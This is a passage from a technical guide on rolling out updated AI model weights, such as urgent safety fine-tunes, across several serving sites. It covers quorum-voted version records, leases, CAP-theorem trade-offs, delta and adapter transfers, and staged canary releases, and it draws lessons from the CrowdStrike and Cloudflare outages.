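| 1 | 5 | Almost none | 17.9 days |
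| 2 | 4 | 1.6 seconds | 8.6 hours |
| 3 | 3 | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |

The first row is read-one-write-all (ROWA). The last row suits the version record best, because an urgent fix needs a write, and a lease can last through a few minutes without reads.

An odd number of machines works best. Four machines need three for a majority, so they tolerate only one failure, the same as three machines do. The textbook chapter *Replication* gives three, five and seven as typical sizes. It also explains that when the network splits, only one side can contain a majority, and that side carries on while the other stops accepting changes. A publisher stranded with two of the five machines therefore can't alter the record.

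The same kind of vote would do little to keep the weights up to date. A majority write would count as complete once three of the five sites had version 8, but users of the other two would still get answers from version 7 unless every prompt ran at three sites. Voting suits the record better because it is perhaps a few hundred bytes long, changes about once a month and needs reading only every few minutes. The machines that vote on it don't hold the weights, so adding more of them doesn't raise the risk of theft. An attacker who controlled three of the five voting machines could still withhold every lease.

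Gifford's system allowed copies with no votes, which he called weak representatives. Users could keep these on their own disks for faster reading, while the voting copies determined which version was current. The weights at each site can likewise be non-voting copies.

Google's Chubby service, for example, keeps small records by vote. Gilbert and Lynch describe it in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* as a simple file system for small files, which other Google systems use to share information about their data. Google usually puts all the machines of one Chubby group in a single data centre for speed. A version record doesn't need that speed, so a developer can spread the voters across continents and cloud providers, where one fault is less likely to stop three of them.

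### How a lease works

If a site had to check with the voters before every prompt, each answer would be delayed by a long-distance round trip. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) addresses a similar delay for workstations that keep copies of files from a shared server. While a workstation holds a lease on a file, it can read its own copy without contacting the server. Before changing the file, the server must get approval from every leaseholder or wait for the leases to expire. In one example, a workstation has a ten-second lease on a typesetting program. If someone installs a new version while the workstation is unreachable, the installation waits at most ten seconds.

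Gray and Cheriton proposed handling "installed files", such as system programs and libraries, separately from other files. Many machines read these files and hardly anyone changes them, which is also true of model weights. In the file traffic they recorded, installed files accounted for almost half of all reads and no writes. Under their proposal, the server regularly extends the leases on these files with a broadcast to every workstation. To update a file, the server leaves it out of the next extension and waits for the existing leases to lapse. It doesn't need a list of leaseholders or any replies.

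With a ten-minute lease, a release to the five sites could work like this:

1. Each site serves version 7 and asks the voters to renew its lease every two minutes.
2. The publisher sends version 8 to every site it can reach, and those sites load it.
3. The publisher writes version 8 to the record. Once three voters have accepted the entry, no site can renew a lease on version 7, because any three voters it asks will include at least one with the new entry.
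4. The publisher tells the sites that have loaded version 8 to switch.
5. Ten minutes after step 3, plus an allowance for clock error, the publisher reports that no site is serving version 7.

The report in step 5 is true even of a site that never replied, but only if the machines that answer users enforce the lease themselves. Withholding decryption keys can add a second barrier, but only for weights the site hasn't loaded yet. Permanently isolated sites need a different arrangement because they can't contact the voters.

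The guarantee also depends on clocks. If a site's clock runs slow, it keeps serving after its lease should have ended. If the publisher's clock runs fast, it reports too early. The opposite errors don't endanger users, since they only make a site stop too soon or a report come too late. A site clock that runs 1% slow stretches a ten-minute lease by six seconds, allowing about 1,200 more answers from the old version. Waiting 11 minutes instead of ten lets the publisher cover any site clock that is up to 9% slow, but no wait is long enough if the clock has stopped, because the lease then never ends.

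Gray and Cheriton note that the clocks can show different times as long as their drift has a known limit, because the server can state the lease as a length of time. The site should start its timer when it sends the renewal request, so that a slow reply shortens the lease instead of extending it. Gray and Cheriton thought clock failures were much rarer than crashes or lost messages. They did not claim protection against a malicious machine, and an attacker who controls a site could ignore the lease.

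### Six hours without contact

Suppose one site has no contact with the publisher, the voters or the other sites from noon to 6 p.m., but users can still reach it. A safety fine-tune, version 8, is due at noon. The comparison ignores transfer time, so a site that can receive version 8 starts serving it immediately.

Under ROWA, the missing site blocks the release, so all five sites stay on version 7. Together they answer 1,000 requests a second for six hours, or 21.6 million requests. Under plain WAA, the other four sites switch at noon, and the cut-off site answers 4.32 million requests with version 7. With a ten-minute lease, that site may have renewed just before noon, so it can answer at most 120,000 requests before it has to stop. It must then refuse the remaining 4.2 million or send them elsewhere.

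| Rule | Sites still on version 7 | Answers from version 7 | Harmful answers, at one per million | Requests refused or sent elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROWA | All five, for six hours | 21.6 million | About 22 | None |
| Plain WAA | One, for six hours | 4.32 million | About 4 | None |
| WAA with a ten-minute lease | One, for up to ten minutes | At most 120,000 | 0.1 | 4.2 million |

Many of the 4.2 million users may still get an answer from the other four sites, which can handle all the traffic if the service has enough spare capacity to lose one site. The cut-off site can't forward requests to the others, so its users' software has to try another site after being refused. Requests that must by law stay in the cut-off site's country would still fail.

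If the site had lost contact only with the publisher and could still reach three voters, it would find the new entry at its next renewal, within about two minutes, and could then fetch version 8 from another site. This is a good reason to keep most of the voters away from the publisher.

Gray and Cheriton's rule is stricter than the one in the table. Their server would hold back version 8 everywhere until the cut-off site's lease ran out. All five sites would stay on version 7 for up to ten minutes and give up to 600,000 answers from it, but no two sites would ever serve different versions. This is ROWA with a time limit, so a missing site delays the release by at most ten minutes instead of six hours. The stricter rule suits releases where mixed versions are dangerous, such as a new model that relies on a new classifier. For an ordinary safety fix, it is better to let the four connected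 sites switch immediately.

### When the version record is out of reach

Leases also make every site depend on the record. If the sites can't reach three voters for longer than the lease, all five stop, even if they are working and version 7 is still current. A six-hour outage of the record, which users wouldn't notice under plain WAA, would with ten-minute leases take the service down for at least five hours and 50 minutes and turn away 21 million requests.

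A ten-minute lease would outlast many of the short outages that occur when voters fail independently, but a failure with a shared cause is a bigger danger. If the sites relied on one system to look up the addresses of all five voters, a mistake like the one behind the AWS disruption of October 2025 would stop the whole service even though every voter was still running.

An attacker could try to cause the same outage by flooding the voters with traffic. With leases, keeping three voters unreachable for more than ten minutes shuts the service down worldwide, whereas under ROWA, taking one site offline blocks a safety fix. The voters should therefore accept connections only from the sites and the publisher, and should be reachable by more than one route.

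### What the CAP theorem rules out

No better protocol could remove this cost entirely. In 2000 the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that a web service can't guarantee consistency, availability and tolerance of network partitions all at once. Gilbert and Lynch, in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, turned this into what is now called the *CAP theorem*. It concerns an asynchronous network, in which machines have no clocks and a message can take any length of time. In such a network, no algorithm can implement a data object for reading and writing that guarantees both of these properties in every fair execution, including those where the network loses messages:

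- **Availability:** every request that a non-failing machine receives eventually gets a response.
- **Atomic consistency:** all operations fit into a single order, as if each had happened at one instant, so a read that starts after a write has finished can't return the old value.

For the proof, suppose the network loses every message between site 5 and the other sites. The publisher writes version 8 on the larger side, and the availability condition requires that write to finish. A user then sends a read to site 5, which must also respond. Site 5 has received the same messages as if there had been no release, so it responds with version 7. That breaks consistency, because the write finished before the read began.

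Gilbert and Lynch prove that the two guarantees remain incompatible even if machines have clocks that all run at the same rate and every message either arrives within a known time or is lost. A system with clocks can make a weaker guarantee that one without them can't, which is that machines return old data only when the network has lost messages.

Kleppmann (2015), in *A Critique of the CAP Theorem*, reports that later debate found the popular summary, "pick any two" of the three properties, misleading. Many writers now prefer to say that a system can be both consistent and available while the network is whole, but must choose between the two when it splits. Kleppmann also points out that the theorem's definition of availability is far from the everyday meaning. It sets no deadline, so a reply after a week counts. It also exempts failed machines, so a system could satisfy it by shutting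 down the isolated ones and counting them as failed. A site that stops serving when its lease lapses does much the same, and its users get no answer.

During a partition, ROWA keeps the sites consistent and able to answer, but no update can be released. Plain WAA lets the update be released, but the cut-off site can keep serving the old version. With a lease, the cut-off site can serve the old version only for a limited time, after which it must stop answering. In their later paper, Gilbert and Lynch describe this kind of compromise, in which the designer limits how out of date the data may be. They acknowledge that such a system guarantees neither strong consistency nor availability, but say that it often makes sense.

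*Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem* (2021) replaces the yes-or-no choice with a numerical relation between inconsistency, unavailability and network delay. In the six-hour example, the time the site spends giving old answers and the time it spends refusing requests add up to six hours, and the lease determines how much goes to each.

### Choosing the length of the lease

Gray and Cheriton chose lease lengths mainly to limit traffic. In their system, a ten-second lease cut file-checking traffic to a tenth of its level without leases, and longer leases reduced it only slightly further. Traffic hardly matters for the version record, because five sites that renew every two minutes make only 150 renewals an hour. A developer can instead set the length by weighing the risk of answers from an old version against the risk of lost service.

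| Lease | Most old answers from one cut-off site | Harmful answers, at one per million | Least downtime if the record is unreachable for six hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 12,000 | 0.01 | 5 hours 59 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 120,000 | 0.1 | 5 hours 50 minutes |
| 1 hour | 720,000 | 0.7 | 5 hours |
| 6 hours | 4.3 million | 4 | None |
| 24 hours | 17.3 million | 17 | None |

The last column assumes that every site renewed its lease just before the outage. In a six-hour outage, sites with one-minute and ten-minute leases lose almost the same amount of serving time. But a one-minute lease would also stop the service during a routine five-minute network problem, which a ten-minute lease would outlast.

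The six-hour comparison overstates the usual benefit of leases because it covers a case where a fix is due just as the site loses contact. With twelve releases a year, the chance of a release falling within a given six hours is about 0.8%. In the other 99.2% of six-hour cut-offs, the site turns away 4.2 million requests even though it still has the current version.

Whether a cut-off site should stop depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the developer has released a fix since the last contact, and *h* the share of requests that the old version answers harmfully and the new one would not. Let *H* be the cost of one such answer, and *C* the cost of turning one request away. Stopping is better when

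*p* × *h* × *H* > *C*

Suppose that *h* is one in a million and that a refused request costs one cent. If a fix has certainly been released, the site should stop when a harmful answer costs more than $10,000. If no release was expected and the site has been cut off for six hours, the threshold is about $1.2 million, even if every release is a safety fix. The harm from helping with a crude phishing email is probably below both thresholds, while the harm from useful help with a biological weapon is far above them. If other sites can take the requests, *C* is close to zero, and the cut-off site should stop in nearly every case.

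The developer can't send instructions to a site that is out of contact, so it has to make this choice in advance. It can attach the instructions to the lease. A lease on a version with no known serious flaw might last a day, while one on a version with a dangerous flaw might last ten minutes.

The developer can also shorten leases before a fix is ready. Suppose it discovers a dangerous flaw in version 7 on Monday and needs until Thursday to train and test version 8. If it switches from 24-hour to ten-minute leases on Monday, every 24-hour lease will have expired by Tuesday, including those held by cut-off sites. Gilbert and Lynch describe a software toolkit, TACT, that lets a system change how up to date its data must be. An airline, for example, can sell seats using slightly outdated figures while a plane is mostly empty, but needs more accurate ones as the plane fills.

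A site could also restrict its service instead of stopping. Gilbert and Lynch point out that different operations can have different guarantees, so a site with a lapsed lease might go on translating documents but refuse questions about chemistry and biology. This works only if the site can reliably tell the two kinds of request apart. The classifier that sorts them may be out of date too, and if the old version's flaw is that dangerous requests can be disguised, the classifier may let them through.

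The 0.8% figure also assumes that cut-offs are unrelated to releases. But an attacker who wants to keep using a flaw has a reason to cut a site off just before the fix arrives. Short leases are therefore worth having all year for a model that could give serious help with a weapon, even though most of the refusals they cause will turn out to be unnecessary.

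## Sending the new weights to each site

A lease can stop a site from serving version 7, but the site can't start serving version 8 until it has the new weights. In the five-site example, each site needs 1 TB, which takes a little over 13 minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits a second. The wait hardly matters for an ordinary release, because the publisher can send the files overnight and change the version record in the morning. But if the release is an urgent safety fix, each site has to either keep serving the old version or turn users away until the transfer finishes.

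### One source or a chain of sites

Suppose the master store is next to site 1 and has a single 10-gigabit external link. If it sends a full copy to each of the four remote sites, 4 TB has to pass through that link, which takes 3,200 seconds, or about 53 minutes.

The order of sending matters under write-all-available. If the store serves one site at a time, the sites have their copies after 800, 1,600, 2,400 and 3,200 seconds. If it splits the link four ways, all four get their copies after 3,200 seconds. Leaving out loading time, the sites answer 1.6 million requests with version 7 when served one at a time and 2.56 million when the link is split. Under read-one-write-all the order makes no difference, since no site switches until the last one is ready.

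A chain is much faster. The store cuts the file into 1,000 pieces of 1 GB and sends them to site 2, which passes each piece on to site 3 while the next one arrives, and so on down to site 5. Each piece takes 0.8 seconds per hop. The last piece reaches site 2 after 800 seconds and needs three more hops, so site 5 has everything after 802.4 seconds. For *n* remote sites, a file of size *S* in *m* equal pieces and links of speed *B*, the time is

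(*m* + *n* − 1) × *S* / (*mB*)

The pieces have to be small to keep the transfer fast. With ten pieces of 100 GB, the transfer takes 1,040 seconds, and if every site waits for the whole file before forwarding it, the time goes back up to 3,200 seconds. With small pieces, extra sites add very little time. A chain of 19 remote sites needs 814 seconds, while a single source sending to all of them would need over four hours. The store has to send every piece at least once, so no arrangement can take less than 800 seconds over this link.

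If site 3 in a chain fails, sites 4 and 5 get nothing more until someone reroutes the chain. A site with a slow link also delays every site behind it, so slow sites belong at the end. Peer-to-peer systems such as BitTorrent reduce both problems by letting each site collect pieces from whichever neighbours have them. But any site that forwards weights needs a fast outgoing link, and limiting outgoing bandwidth is one of the better defences against theft.

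The developer can avoid forwarding by putting the files in a cloud storage service with enough capacity to serve all four sites at once. The storage service then counts as another place in the theft formula, unless the files are encrypted and the key is stored elsewhere.

If a site runs 100 working copies and each fetches the weights separately over the site's 10-gigabit link, the transfers total 100 TB and take 22 hours. It is faster to send one copy over the link and have the machines share it over the local network. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches between two AWS regions. In one set-up, each of eight receiving machines downloaded the update from cloud storage. In the other, one machine received it and passed it on through a tree, in which each machine forwards to two more. The tree was 1.13 times as fast for a 30-billion-parameter model and 1.36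 times as fast for a trillion-parameter one. The gap was small because the eight machines could download in parallel, and it would be much larger on a single shared link.

### Seconds inside a cluster, minutes or hours between sites

Published times for moving a trillion-parameter model range from a few seconds to well over an hour, mainly because the networks differ so much. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites Moonshot's figure of about 20 seconds for updating Kimi K2 across thousands of GPUs. ByteDance's test on 1,024 GPUs took 5.3 seconds. Both figures come from fast networks built for training. In Hu and colleagues' own cluster, each machine could exchange about 280 GB a second with the others, 224 times what the example's link carries. With the special network hardware switched off, the rate fell to 22.7 GB a second, still 18 times the link's speed.

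Jiang and colleagues needed 12.5 minutes to move a 247 GB model from one AWS region to another, and 87.5 minutes to move a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter. At the speed of the larger transfer, the 1 TB in our example would take about 40 minutes, three times as long as calculated above. Their figure includes uploading the files to cloud storage and then downloading them to every receiving machine. Ordinary internet connections can be slower still. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) cites a training run by the company Prime Intellect in which transferring 62 GB took 14 minutes on average. At that speed, 1 TB would take nearly four hours.

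Within a cluster, the usual method is a collective broadcast, in which senders and receivers form one group and all take part in the transfer. Jiang and colleagues avoid this between clusters because a failure on one side can stall the other. Most systems for distant sites instead pass the weights through shared storage. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trained its Composer 2 model with three or sometimes four clusters around the world, according to *Why Building Mega Clusters Is Wrong*, a post by Fireworks, which sells this kind of service. Hugging Face reports that Cursor's trainer uploads compressed weight changes to shared storage at every step, and each cluster downloads them independently.

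This arrangement separates a small control message from the bulk data. In Hugging Face's system, the trainer sends the server a short message containing only the names of the storage folder and the file, and the server then fetches the file. A developer with five public sites can use the version record in the same way. The record names version 8 and gives its fingerprint, while the terabyte of weights travels by whatever route is fastest. A site can even take the files from a neighbour or a storage company it doesn't fully trust, because it can check them against the fingerprint.

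The trainer should announce an update only after uploading all its files, so that no receiver starts on an incomplete set. Miahi and Belilovsky's trainer does this by then publishing a "ready" marker.

### Sending only the weights that changed

If versions 7 and 8 have many weights in common, the developer can send a delta instead of the full terabyte. *PULSE*, the system that Miahi and Belilovsky built, makes and applies one as follows:

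1. The trainer converts both versions to the number format that the receivers use and compares them bit by bit.
2. For each weight that differs, it records the position and the new value.
3. It sorts the positions and stores the gaps between them, which are smaller numbers. Positions 40, 130 and 290 become 40, 90 and 160. It then compresses the result.
4. The receiver decompresses the file and writes the new values over the old ones.
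5. The receiver computes a fingerprint of the complete rebuilt model and compares it with the trainer's.

The last step has to check the whole model, because a check of the delta file alone would miss an altered weight that the delta doesn't touch. PULSE took 0.8 seconds to check a 14 GB model. At that speed, checking 1 TB would take about a minute, which may be longer than downloading the delta.

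Comparing the two versions is slower than predicting which weights have changed, but it is much safer. Hugging Face's engineers tried to predict the changes from the optimiser's internal statistics and found only about 30% of them. A model rebuilt from such a delta would have kept the old values for most of the changed weights.

The trainer sends new values instead of differences because adding a difference to the old value can introduce a small rounding error, and these errors build up over many updates. Jiang and colleagues instead avoid rounding errors by sending, for most weights, a mask that marks which bits to flip. If the last two bits of a weight change from 01 to 10, the mask ends in 11 and is otherwise all zeros, which compress well. In tests on two models, using masks wherever possible made the files 38–40% smaller than sending only new values. However, applying a mask twice restores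 the old value. When a transfer fails partway, it may be unclear which masks the receiver has applied, so the system starts again with new values, which are safe to write any number of times.

Sites with different hardware may split and rearrange the same weights differently. Jiang and colleagues identify each change by its position in the model's standard published layout, and each receiver's loading software finds the corresponding location in its own memory. The same delta therefore works at every site that uses the same number format, but a site that serves the model in another format needs its own delta.

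### Why most weights stay the same

In reinforcement learning, almost every weight changes a little at every step, but most of the changes disappear when the trainer rounds the weights for serving. The trainer keeps a copy in FP32, a 32-bit format, but usually sends the receivers BF16, which has only 128 values between one power of two and the next. A weight has to change by roughly 1/256 of its size to move to the neighbouring BF16 value.

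For a weight of 0.01, that is about 0.00004. Adam, the standard training algorithm, moves most weights by about the learning rate at each step, whatever the size of the gradient. Miahi and Belilovsky prove that, leaving aside a separate term called weight decay, a step can't in the long run exceed

η √((1 − β₁) / (1 − β₂))

where η is the learning rate and β₁ and β₂ determine how quickly Adam forgets past gradients. With values common in language models (0.9 and 0.95), the limit is 1.41η. At a learning rate of 0.000003, a weight of 0.01 therefore needs around 13 steps in the same direction before its BF16 value changes. The small steps aren't lost, because they accumulate in the trainer's 32-bit copy. In the five models that Miahi and Belilovsky examined, 95–98% of weights were large enough for a typical step to disappear in rounding.

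The share of weights that change therefore depends heavily on the number format. Hu and colleagues measured it for a 30-billion-parameter model:

| Format | Weights that changed in one update |
|---|---|
| FP32 | 99.5% |
| FP16 | 2.4% |
| BF16 | 0.6% |
| FP8 | 0.07% |

The example's model uses one byte per parameter, as FP8 does. If only 0.07% of its weights changed, and each change took one byte for the value and two for the gap, the delta would be about 2 GB. It could be larger, because some formats store a shared scale factor for a group of weights, and Jiang and colleagues point out that a change in the factor alone can alter many of the converted values.

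The changes are also scattered. Hu and colleagues found that each update changed at least one weight in about 95% of the model's matrices and other blocks of weights. Even in a mixture-of-experts model, where each fragment of text passes through only a few experts, 98% of the expert blocks changed in every one of ten updates. Skipping unchanged blocks therefore can't shrink a delta much, so it has to list the individual weights that changed.

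### Deltas in practice

A delta takes up a larger share of the full model than the share of weights that changed, because each change needs a position as well as a value. In BF16, a full copy uses two bytes per weight, while a simple delta uses six per change, two for the value and four for the position. If a fraction ρ of the weights change, the delta is smaller than the full copy by a factor of

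1 / (3ρ)

When 0.62% of the weights change, a simple delta is 54 times smaller than the full model, and Hu and colleagues calculate that compression makes it about 100 times smaller. If more than a third of the weights change, the simple delta is larger than the model.

In *AReaL-DTE* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), fewer than 2% of weights changed between versions, but the files were about 6% of the size of the full model because they also had to store the positions of the changed weights. Hugging Face quotes an average delta of about 2% for a trillion-parameter model, but this is the vendor Fireworks' own figure. In its post on mega clusters, Fireworks gives a higher typical delta of 3–5% of the model, but illustrates it with generated data.

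| Source | Parameters | Full copy | Delta | Times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miahi and Belilovsky | 7 billion | 14 GB | 0.108 GB | 130 |
| Peng and colleagues | 30 billion | 44.5 GB | 2.5–2.9 GB | 16 |
| Jiang and colleagues, 3% changed | 120 billion | 247 GB | 5.9 GB | 42 |
| Hu and colleagues, without compression | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 31 GB | 43 |
| Fireworks, quoted by Hugging Face | 1 trillion | 1,024 GiB | 20.3 GiB | 50 |

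The learning rate explains part of the spread. Miahi and Belilovsky got their factor of 130 at a learning rate of 0.000001. At three times that rate, more weights crossed a rounding boundary and the factor fell to 79.

Over a 10-gigabit link, Fireworks' delta would take 17 seconds and its full snapshot nearly 15 minutes. Miahi and Belilovsky report a similar difference at 400 megabits a second. A receiver one step behind needed 3.9 seconds to download, apply and check a delta, while one starting from nothing needed 281 seconds for the full 14 GB.

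Transfer time depends on more than file size. Jiang and colleagues timed four systems on a 235-billion-parameter model between the two AWS regions. ByteCheckpoint, which sends every weight, took 47 minutes. The other three send only the changes: PULSE took 13 minutes, AReaL-DTE 3.5 minutes, and the team's own system, NeMo-DCR, 28.5 seconds. They attribute most of the difference between these three to how much the stages overlap. NeMo-DCR sends the first changes while it is still finding the rest, whereas the others mostly finish one stage before starting the next. As in most such comparisons, the fastest system was built by the team that ran the test. For a trillion-parameter model, NeMo-DCR took 150–300 seconds instead of 87.5 minutes, but that model was synthetic and the team chose which 3% or 5% of its weights would change.

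Jiang and colleagues estimate that, with the 32 training GPUs they used, deltas stop being worthwhile above about 200 gigabits a second, because sending all the weights is then quicker than working out what has changed. Few links between distant data centres are likely to give one model that much capacity.

### When a delta goes missing

A delta works only on the version it was made from. Take a model with three weights:

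| Version | Weights | Delta from the version before |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10, 20, 30 | |
| 8 | 11, 20, 30 | First weight becomes 11 |
| 9 | 11, 20, 31 | Third weight becomes 31 |

A site that misses version 8 and applies the delta for version 9 ends up with 10, 20, 31, which matches neither version. A trillion-weight model with the same error might still run normally and give plausible answers. Checking the fingerprint of the complete model would reveal the error, as would a label on the delta naming the version it requires. Fireworks includes such a label in its deltas.

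The site then has to get the missing delta or start again from a full copy. Any site that joins late or loses its disk has the same problem, so the publisher periodically sends out a full copy. Hugging Face does this every 10 updates by default, PULSE every 50, and Fireworks every 25 in its example. Shortening the interval leaves a new receiver fewer deltas to apply, but the trainer has to upload full copies more often. In PULSE, a new receiver may need a 14 GB copy and up to 49 deltas of 108 MB, or about 19 GB in total.

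PULSE goes back to the last full copy whenever a receiver has missed more than one update. In Miahi and Belilovsky's timings, a full copy followed by nine deltas took 315 seconds, and only 35 of those seconds were spent on the deltas. A receiver that still had an undamaged older version could have saved most of that time by applying the missing deltas in order.

Public releases are rare enough to avoid long chains of deltas. With one version a month, the developer can publish each version both as a full copy and as a delta from the previous one. A site that is one version behind takes the delta, and any other site takes the full copy. The site should build the new version beside the old one, so that an interrupted update leaves a complete model on disk. Training systems often update the weights directly in accelerator memory to save space, and an interruption can leave a mixture of old and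 new weights. Jiang and colleagues tested their recovery method by repeatedly killing receivers during updates. The surviving receivers passed every check after a retry, which took about 1.6 times as long as a first attempt.

Deltas also need protection against theft, because a thief who already has version 7 could use an intercepted delta to build version 8. Without the delta, the stolen copy would stay at version 7. An outsider with no earlier copy would get only the few weights that changed.

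### Does the saving hold for a safety fine-tune?

The small deltas above come from versions at most a few training steps apart, while a safety fine-tune may span hundreds. But the number of changed weights grows much more slowly than the number of steps. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 1% of BF16 weights changed in one step, and fewer than 3% differed after 32 steps. The same weights tend to change repeatedly. By the tenth update in Hu and colleagues' test, roughly three-quarters of the weights that changed had changed before. For checkpoints further apart, Miahi and Belilovsky cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning changed 5–30% of a model's parameters.

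If those shares held for the example's model, the delta would be between 100 and 425 GB before compression. With 5% changed, each of the 50 billion changes needs about one byte for the distance from the previous change and one for the new value. With 30% changed, it takes less space to mark every weight as changed or unchanged, which needs one bit per weight or 125 GB in total, and then add 300 GB of new values. The delta would be about two to ten times smaller than the full copy, compared with the factor of 50 that Fireworks reports.

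A safety fine-tune could also behave differently from these training runs, none of which included safety training. Miahi and Belilovsky trained their models on mathematics and programming, and Jiang and colleagues used software engineering tasks. Miahi and Belilovsky mention earlier work that found a similar pattern in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers often use to teach refusals. But if the developer trains the model on written examples of good answers, the learning rate is usually higher, and more weights will cross a rounding boundary. The developer can build the delta before the release and compare its size with that of the full copy.

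Over a fast link, even a delta much smaller than the full copy may shorten a release only slightly, because the site still has to load the model after the transfer, which may take another 15 to 20 minutes. On a 10-gigabit link, a delta might reduce the total from about half an hour to about 20 minutes. On a 100-megabit link, the full copy takes 22 hours to transfer and the delta takes 2 to 9.5 hours, so deltas are most useful for sites with slow connections.

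### Sending an adapter instead

An adapter, the add-on that leaves the original weights unchanged, is often smaller than any of these deltas. At two bytes per number, a rank-16 adapter for the example's model would be about 9 GB if every matrix were 7,168 by 7,168, or 20 GB if every one were 7,168 by 2,048.

| What the developer sends | Size | Time at 10 gigabits a second | Time at 100 megabits a second |
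|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | 1,000 GB | 13 minutes | 22 hours |
| Delta, 30% of weights changed | 425 GB | 6 minutes | 9.4 hours |
| Delta, 5% of weights changed | 100 GB | 80 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| Delta, at Fireworks' ratio | 20 GB | 16 seconds | 27 minutes |
| Rank-16 adapter | 9–20 GB | 7–16 seconds | 12–27 minutes |

An adapter's size depends on its rank, not on how long it was trained, so a thousand steps of fine-tuning produce a file no larger than ten steps do. Hu and colleagues send adapters whole because nearly every number in them changes at each update, so sending a delta would save little.

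Adapters also avoid the problem of missing deltas. Each new adapter replaces the last one and needs only the original weights, so a site that missed the previous adapter can still load the latest. For an urgent fix to sites with slow links, this may matter as much as the adapter's small size. But a small adapter limits how much training can change the model, so the developer has to test whether the fix works as well as a full fine-tune would.

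Some developers will prefer to merge the adapter into the weights so that the site doesn't have to run the two separately. If the developer merges them before sending, each site again needs a full copy of the new weights or a delta. If each site does the merging, the transfer stays small, but different chips may round the sums slightly differently. Two sites could then follow the same instructions correctly and end up with different fingerprints, so the developer would have to specify the arithmetic exactly or do the merging on one type of machine.

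## Switching to the new version and going back

Having version 8 on disk at every site doesn't mean that users should get its answers straight away. A careful release goes through six steps:

1. Each site loads version 8 on some of its machines while version 7 goes on answering users from the rest.
2. Engineers test version 8 on every type of chip that will run it. They compare scores over many prompts, because the exact wording of answers varies anyway.
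3. The gateway sends version 8 a small share of real requests. Engineers call this a *canary*, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas.
4. If nothing goes wrong, the developer increases the share in stages.
5. The remaining machines switch, and the developer changes the version record so that no site can renew a lease on version 7.
6. The developer keeps version 7 within reach for a while, in case version 8 turns out to be faulty.

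### Room for two versions

Suppose again that each site has 800 accelerators and runs 100 working copies on eight accelerators each. Eight H200s can't hold both the old and new versions at 1 TB each, so a site would need 1,600 accelerators to keep both ready at full capacity. Disk space is a much smaller problem, since storing the second version takes only another terabyte.

The cheaper method is to *drain* part of the site and then reload it. Draining means sending those copies no new requests and letting them finish the answers they have started. With 25% spare capacity across the service, a site can carry its normal traffic on 80 copies and reload the other 20. If a batch takes 10 minutes to drain and 20 to load, five batches take two and a half hours. The developer can also close one whole site at a time while the other four carry its traffic.

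| Method | Time for all five sites | Requests refused if another site fails meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of every site, all sites together | 2.5 hours | 20% |
| A fifth of one site at a time | 12.5 hours | 5% |
| One whole site at a time | 2.5 hours | 25% |

Closing whole sites keeps each site on a single version, but it doesn't work for requests that must by law stay in the closed site's country. All three methods use spare capacity that would otherwise cover an outage, so the slow method is best for an ordinary release.

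Going back to version 7 after the last batch has switched takes another two and a half hours. To make a partial return faster, the developer can leave the last 20 copies at each site on version 7 for a day. Those copies could take back a quarter of the traffic immediately.

### Why a staged release breaks write-all

Both update rules call for updating every reachable copy. A staged release holds version 8 back from some copies that could run it, because write-all would spread a faulty version just as widely as a good one. If version 8 fails on every request and engineers need ten minutes to notice, a release to all five sites at once loses 600,000 requests, while a canary with 1% of the traffic loses 6,000. During the staged release, the version record has to permit both versions, or the leases would stop the sites still on version 7.

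The theft formula also gives the chance that a canary hits a fault at least once, with requests in place of sites and the share of requests affected in place of each site's risk. A ten-minute canary with 1% of the traffic handles 6,000 requests. It has a 99.8% chance of hitting a fault that affects one request in 1,000, but only a 0.6% chance for one that affects one in a million. Running the canary for a full day raises the chance for the rarer fault to only 58%. A canary therefore finds crashes quickly but can't show that the new version has stopped giving a rare harmful answer. To check that, engineers need test prompts written to trigger the flaw.

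The canary also has to include every type of chip. When AWS launched Claude Fable 5, it gradually opened access to more customer accounts. Staging a release by customer limits how many people a fault affects, but it may leave some hardware untested until late in the rollout.

### What an urgent fix can skip

Suppose the ordinary schedule sends 1% of the traffic to version 8 on the first day, 10% on the second and 50% on the third. Leaving out loading time, version 7 answers 206 million requests before the switch is complete. If version 8 is a safety fine-tune and version 7 gives one harmful answer per million requests, the schedule results in about 206 harmful answers.

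In an emergency, the developer can reload a fifth of every site, run a ten-minute canary with 1% of the traffic, and then reload the remaining batches without a break. Version 7 then answers 5.1 million requests and gives about five harmful answers. Skipping the canary would prevent only 0.6 harmful answers, too few to justify giving up the only test on real traffic.

An urgent release can skip the days of watching user ratings and the pauses between stages. It should keep the test on each type of chip, the prompts that trigger the flaw, the short canary and a way to return to the old version. If a classifier or system prompt can reduce the harm, the developer should send that out first, while the weights are still loading.

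An outage outside AI shows what can happen when urgent changes bypass the usual stages. The security company CrowdStrike released its software in stages, beginning with its own staff, but did not stage its rapid updates about new threats. On 19 July 2024, one such update crashed Windows computers. A bug in the program that checked updates had let the faulty file through. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which spared only computers that hadn't yet received it. CrowdStrike then promised to stage the rapid updates too, starting with a canary.

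The other outage happened on 5 December 2025, while the internet company Cloudflare was rolling out protection in stages against a serious flaw in widely used web software. An internal testing tool didn't support the update, so engineers turned the tool off. They didn't regard this as part of the fix, and used a system that reaches every server within seconds. The change triggered an old bug that affected sites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic for 25 minutes. Cloudflare had used the same off switch in earlier incidents, but never on that kind of rule (Cloudflare, 2025). The correction took about a minute to spread, so nearly all of the outage was spent finding the cause and deciding to reverse the change.

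Cloudflare has since moved such settings to staged release with automatic reversal. In April 2026 it also ran an emergency drill with more than 200 staff. A model developer has the same reason to practise going back to the previous version, because an untested emergency procedure can cause a new emergency.

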